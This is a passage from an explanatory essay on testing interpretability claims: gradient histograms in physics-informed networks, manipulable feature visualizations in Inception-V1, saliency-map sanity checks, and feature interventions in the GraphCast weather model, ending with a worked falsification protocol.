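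Each diagnosis led to a remedy that lowered the error, whether a heavier boundary weight, a different architecture or a better optimizer, so a remedy's success is weaker evidence that its diagnosis is correct. The basic observation in the histograms has held up, and *Per-Loss Adapters for Gradient Conflict in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) still treats the imbalance in gradient size as critical, alongside direction. But the 2020 claim by Wang, Teng and Perdikaris that this imbalance is the "leading mode of failure" now looks too strong.

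### Pictures that a network can fake

The gradient histograms were incomplete but led to a useful experiment. Feature visualizations, the synthetic images that maximize a unit's activation, fared much worse. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested whether they could completely change a unit's visualization without changing how the unit responds to ordinary photographs.

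They started with Inception-V1, an image classifier, and two of its output units. Unit F responds to feathers and unit D to donuts. They then added a small classifier E, which returns 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. This is an easy distinction, because a feature visualization never comes to look like a photograph. Two further units act as gates, and a final unit A adds their outputs. With ReLU(z) standing for the larger of z and 0, and k for a large constant, the wiring amounts to

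B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C.

Suppose k = 100 and a photograph of feathers gives F = 8 and D = 3. Since E = 1 for the photograph, B is ReLU(−97) = 0 and C is 8, so A behaves exactly like the feather unit. During feature visualization, E = 0, so C is zero and A equals D. The procedure therefore produces an image of a donut, even though donuts have no effect on A in any photograph.

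Geirhos and colleagues repeated the circuit for every output unit to shuffle the whole layer's visualizations, and in another version they made the visualizations show the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because the classifier E was correct 99.49% of the time. The researchers also manipulated visualizations without a classifier, by adding units to another network, ResNet-50, that stay inactive unless an activation exceeds any that natural images produce. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly identical visualizations, and accuracy did not change.

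A vector field can have the same fault without anyone planting it, as the three circle fields showed.

Deliberate tampering is rare, so the more important test used an unmodified Inception-V1. If the visualization for the "cat" output explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate much the same units in the preceding layers as photographs of cats do. Geirhos and colleagues compared activations in each layer by rank correlation, scaled so that 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class and 0 means as similar as two photographs of different classes. The visualizations scored about 0 in the first two thirds of the layers, and similarity rose only in the last third.

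Geirhos and colleagues accept that a synthetic image need not match a photograph in the early layers, since their textures can differ. But they argue that a good visualization should still match in the middle layers, which supposedly detect parts of objects. They tested only visualizations of output units, so the result doesn't directly cover units in the hidden layers. They still recommend the method for exploration, but not for confirming a hypothesis.

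Their theorem limits what anyone could infer from such pictures, however well made. Suppose a unit's output f(x) lies between 0 and 1, and a user learns only where f is largest and smallest and its values at those two inputs. The user can guess the value halfway between them and be wrong by at most half the range. The theorem is that no method of interpreting the pictures can guarantee a smaller error, whether f is an arbitrary function, a neural network or even an increasing function. For every f there is another function of the same kind that has the same pictures and on which the method's largest error is at least half the range. A companion theorem shows that the user can't reliably tell even whether f(x) is closer to its maximum or its minimum.

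Very simple functions have the same problem. Let f(x, y) = px + (1 − p)y on the unit square, for some p between 0 and 1. For every p, the minimum is 0 at (0, 0) and the maximum is 1 at (1, 1), so the pictures are the same. But f(1, 0) = p, which could be 0.1 or 0.9. With a single input variable, the two extremes completely determine the straight line, so this is one of the few cases where the method is provably reliable.

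These worst-case results rule out a guarantee, but pictures of extremes may still carry some information about typical networks, as Zimmermann and colleagues' experiment suggests. The results don't apply to a complete graph of a unit's output, such as a heatmap over a two-variable state space.

### Claims that can fail

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that an attractive picture makes people feel they understand a network, whether or not the picture is faithful to it. They ask researchers to turn the intuitions they get from pictures into specific hypotheses that an experiment could refute, and to state what a null result would look like. They also ask researchers to report measurements instead of selected examples, and to run controlled experiments on whether a method helps people.

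Saliency maps highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of some networks with random ones, and many methods for making these maps returned almost the same maps as before. A simple edge detector, which uses no network, produced similar pictures. The maps looked sensible because edges also stand out to people. Researchers had used these methods widely, including on medical images, before anyone ran this control.

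Leavitt and Morcos endorse a further requirement, that a saliency method should give identical results for two networks with identical outputs. This makes sense for a picture of the function a network has learned, but it can't be required of a picture of mechanism, which has to distinguish between two predator–prey networks that compute the same rate in different ways. A claim about mechanism has to predict something that depends on the network's internals, such as what happens when a researcher disables one unit.

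### Changing features inside a weather model

*Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025) tests this on GraphCast, a Google DeepMind weather model with 36.7 million parameters. GraphCast predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead, then feeds its predictions back in to forecast further. MacMillan and Ouellette trained a sparse autoencoder on the eighth of the model's 16 processing layers. The autoencoder rewrote the 512 activations at each point of the model's internal mesh as a combination of at most 32 active features out of 4,096.

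One feature in GraphCast was active around tropical cyclones in all major ocean basins. As a cyclone detector it had an F1 score of 0.48, where 1 is perfect, while the best single unit scored 0.01. This is only a correlation, and MacMillan and Ouellette point out that the feature might respond to any strong rotation at the right latitudes. To test whether GraphCast used the feature, they multiplied its activation by a constant at every step of a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida. Reducing the activation by up to 50% weakened the storm and increasing it by up to 10% strengthened it, in the expected order. Increasing it by 50% produced a physically impossible runaway storm.

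At the moderate settings, wind speed and pressure changed together roughly as the balance of forces around a real cyclone requires. MacMillan and Ouellette add that this may be due to later layers correcting the disturbance rather than to the feature itself. They also trained an autoencoder on a GraphCast with random weights, and the features it found had daily and yearly cycles too. A plot of a feature that rises and falls with the seasons is therefore no evidence that the model learned anything about them.

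The experiment on Ida involved only the cyclone feature, so it doesn't show whether boosting other features would have had a similar effect. In *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, Gu and Last (2026) added controls and used seven storms. They chose one feature associated with convection and one with low-level rotation (vorticity), and scaled only the part of each activation above its normal level on days without storms. If the normal level is 1 and the current activation is 5, a scaling factor of 0 gives 1 and a factor of 2 gives 9.

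Setting the factor to 0 for the convection features removed a median of 2.5 hPa from the storm's predicted fall in pressure, and doing so for the vorticity features removed 3.0 hPa. For control features that are active equally often over the whole globe, it removed less than 0.1 hPa. This control is weaker than it appears, because inside the storms those features were active at only about 2% of the level of the convection group, so scaling them would change almost nothing whatever they do. Random directions applied at equal strength are a better control, but Gu and Last ran them only for a group of three convection features and left them out of this comparison.

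GraphCast tends to underpredict how fast cyclones intensify, so Gu and Last also amplified the features to see whether the forecasts improved. The table gives the median error in minimum pressure across the seven storms.

| Forecast | Best setting for each storm, chosen afterwards | Setting chosen from the other six storms |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 6.40 hPa | 6.40 hPa |
| Convection amplified | 2.37 hPa | 7.43 hPa |
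| Vorticity amplified | 2.54 hPa | 2.54 hPa |
| Simple statistical correction | | 2.28 hPa |

The 51% median reduction that the abstract reports for convection comes from choosing the best setting for each storm afterwards, which can never make a forecast worse because one setting leaves the feature unchanged. When the setting for each storm was chosen from the other storms, five forecasts improved, but the error rose from 4.87 to 12.88 hPa for Typhoon Haishen and from 1.81 to 7.54 hPa for Typhoon Haiyan. The vorticity feature kept its advantage, although adding the average past error to the forecast did slightly better without changing the network. The intervention supports the claim that GraphCast uses these features to predict intensity, but gives much less support for using the convection feature to correct forecasts.

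All these errors are measured against ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that GraphCast learned from. For these storms, ERA5's minimum pressures are more than 40 hPa higher than the best measurements. A forecast can therefore move closer to ERA5 without being accurate about the storm.

Gu and Last also showed that discarding features whose maps don't look like weather can remove one that the forecast depends on. MacMillan and Ouellette had found features that follow the points of the model's mesh rather than the weather, and had described them as "spurious and potentially undesirable". When Gu and Last switched off one of these features, the global error in two-day forecasts of a standard pressure-height field rose by 1.50 metres, or 19%. Switching off a feature with similar coverage of the globe made almost no difference. Other mesh features had smaller effects.

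### A worked protocol

The gradient histogram of a PINN suits a complete test because the claim is specific and the runs are short. The example here is the Helmholtz problem, which has a known true solution. For an equation without one, a careful conventional simulation could supply the reference. In the table, a seed is a number that fixes a network's random starting weights and training points.

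| Element | Choice |
|---|---|
| Claim read off the plot | The error is large because the boundary gradients are much smaller than the residual gradients. |
| Prediction | Making the two equally large will at least halve the relative error. |
| Change | Multiply the boundary loss by a fixed weight w. Set w from the gradients in five pilot runs, and leave those runs out of the results. |
| Check on the change | Record both gradient sizes every 1,000 updates. They should stay within a factor of three of each other. |
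| Controls | Train one copy with no extra weight. Train another with w on the residual at randomly chosen interior points, as many as there are boundary points. |
| Seeds | 20, with all three versions starting from the same weights for each seed. |
| Result that would refute the claim | The check succeeds, but the boundary-weighted network has less than half the error of both controls in fewer than 15 of the 20 seeds. |

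The control applies w to interior points because a heavy weight on any small group of points might help training. If that version improves as much as the boundary-weighted one, the boundary gradients were not the reason for the improvement.

If the boundary weight made no difference, the weighted network would beat the unweighted one in at most half the seeds on average, and the probability of reaching the threshold of 15 successes in 20 seeds would be at most 2.1%. If the weight halves the error in 90% of seeds, the probability of reaching 15 is 98.9%. Ten seeds with a threshold of nine would keep the false positive rate near 1%, but would miss the same effect about a quarter of the time.

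The experiment takes 65 runs, including the pilots. Wang, Teng and Perdikaris needed 200 seconds on a laptop for a Klein–Gordon run of 40,000 updates, so at that speed all 65 would take under four hours. The alignment of the gradients is worth recording in the same runs. If the gradients match in size but the error stays high and the cosine between them is close to −1, the next hypothesis is that their directions conflict. Testing that needs new seeds and its own control.

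If the gradient sizes never come close to matching, the change did not work and the experiment has not tested the claim. A refutation would apply only to the equation and network tested. Wang, Teng and Perdikaris probably met such a case in the flow of a fluid in a square box with a moving lid. All four of their models failed, including both with automatic weights. They suspected their formulation of the problem, in which the network returned velocity and pressure separately and had to learn that the fluid can't be compressed. They replaced the velocity with a single function whose derivatives give a flow that automatically satisfies this condition, and report that training became stable and the predictions accurate.
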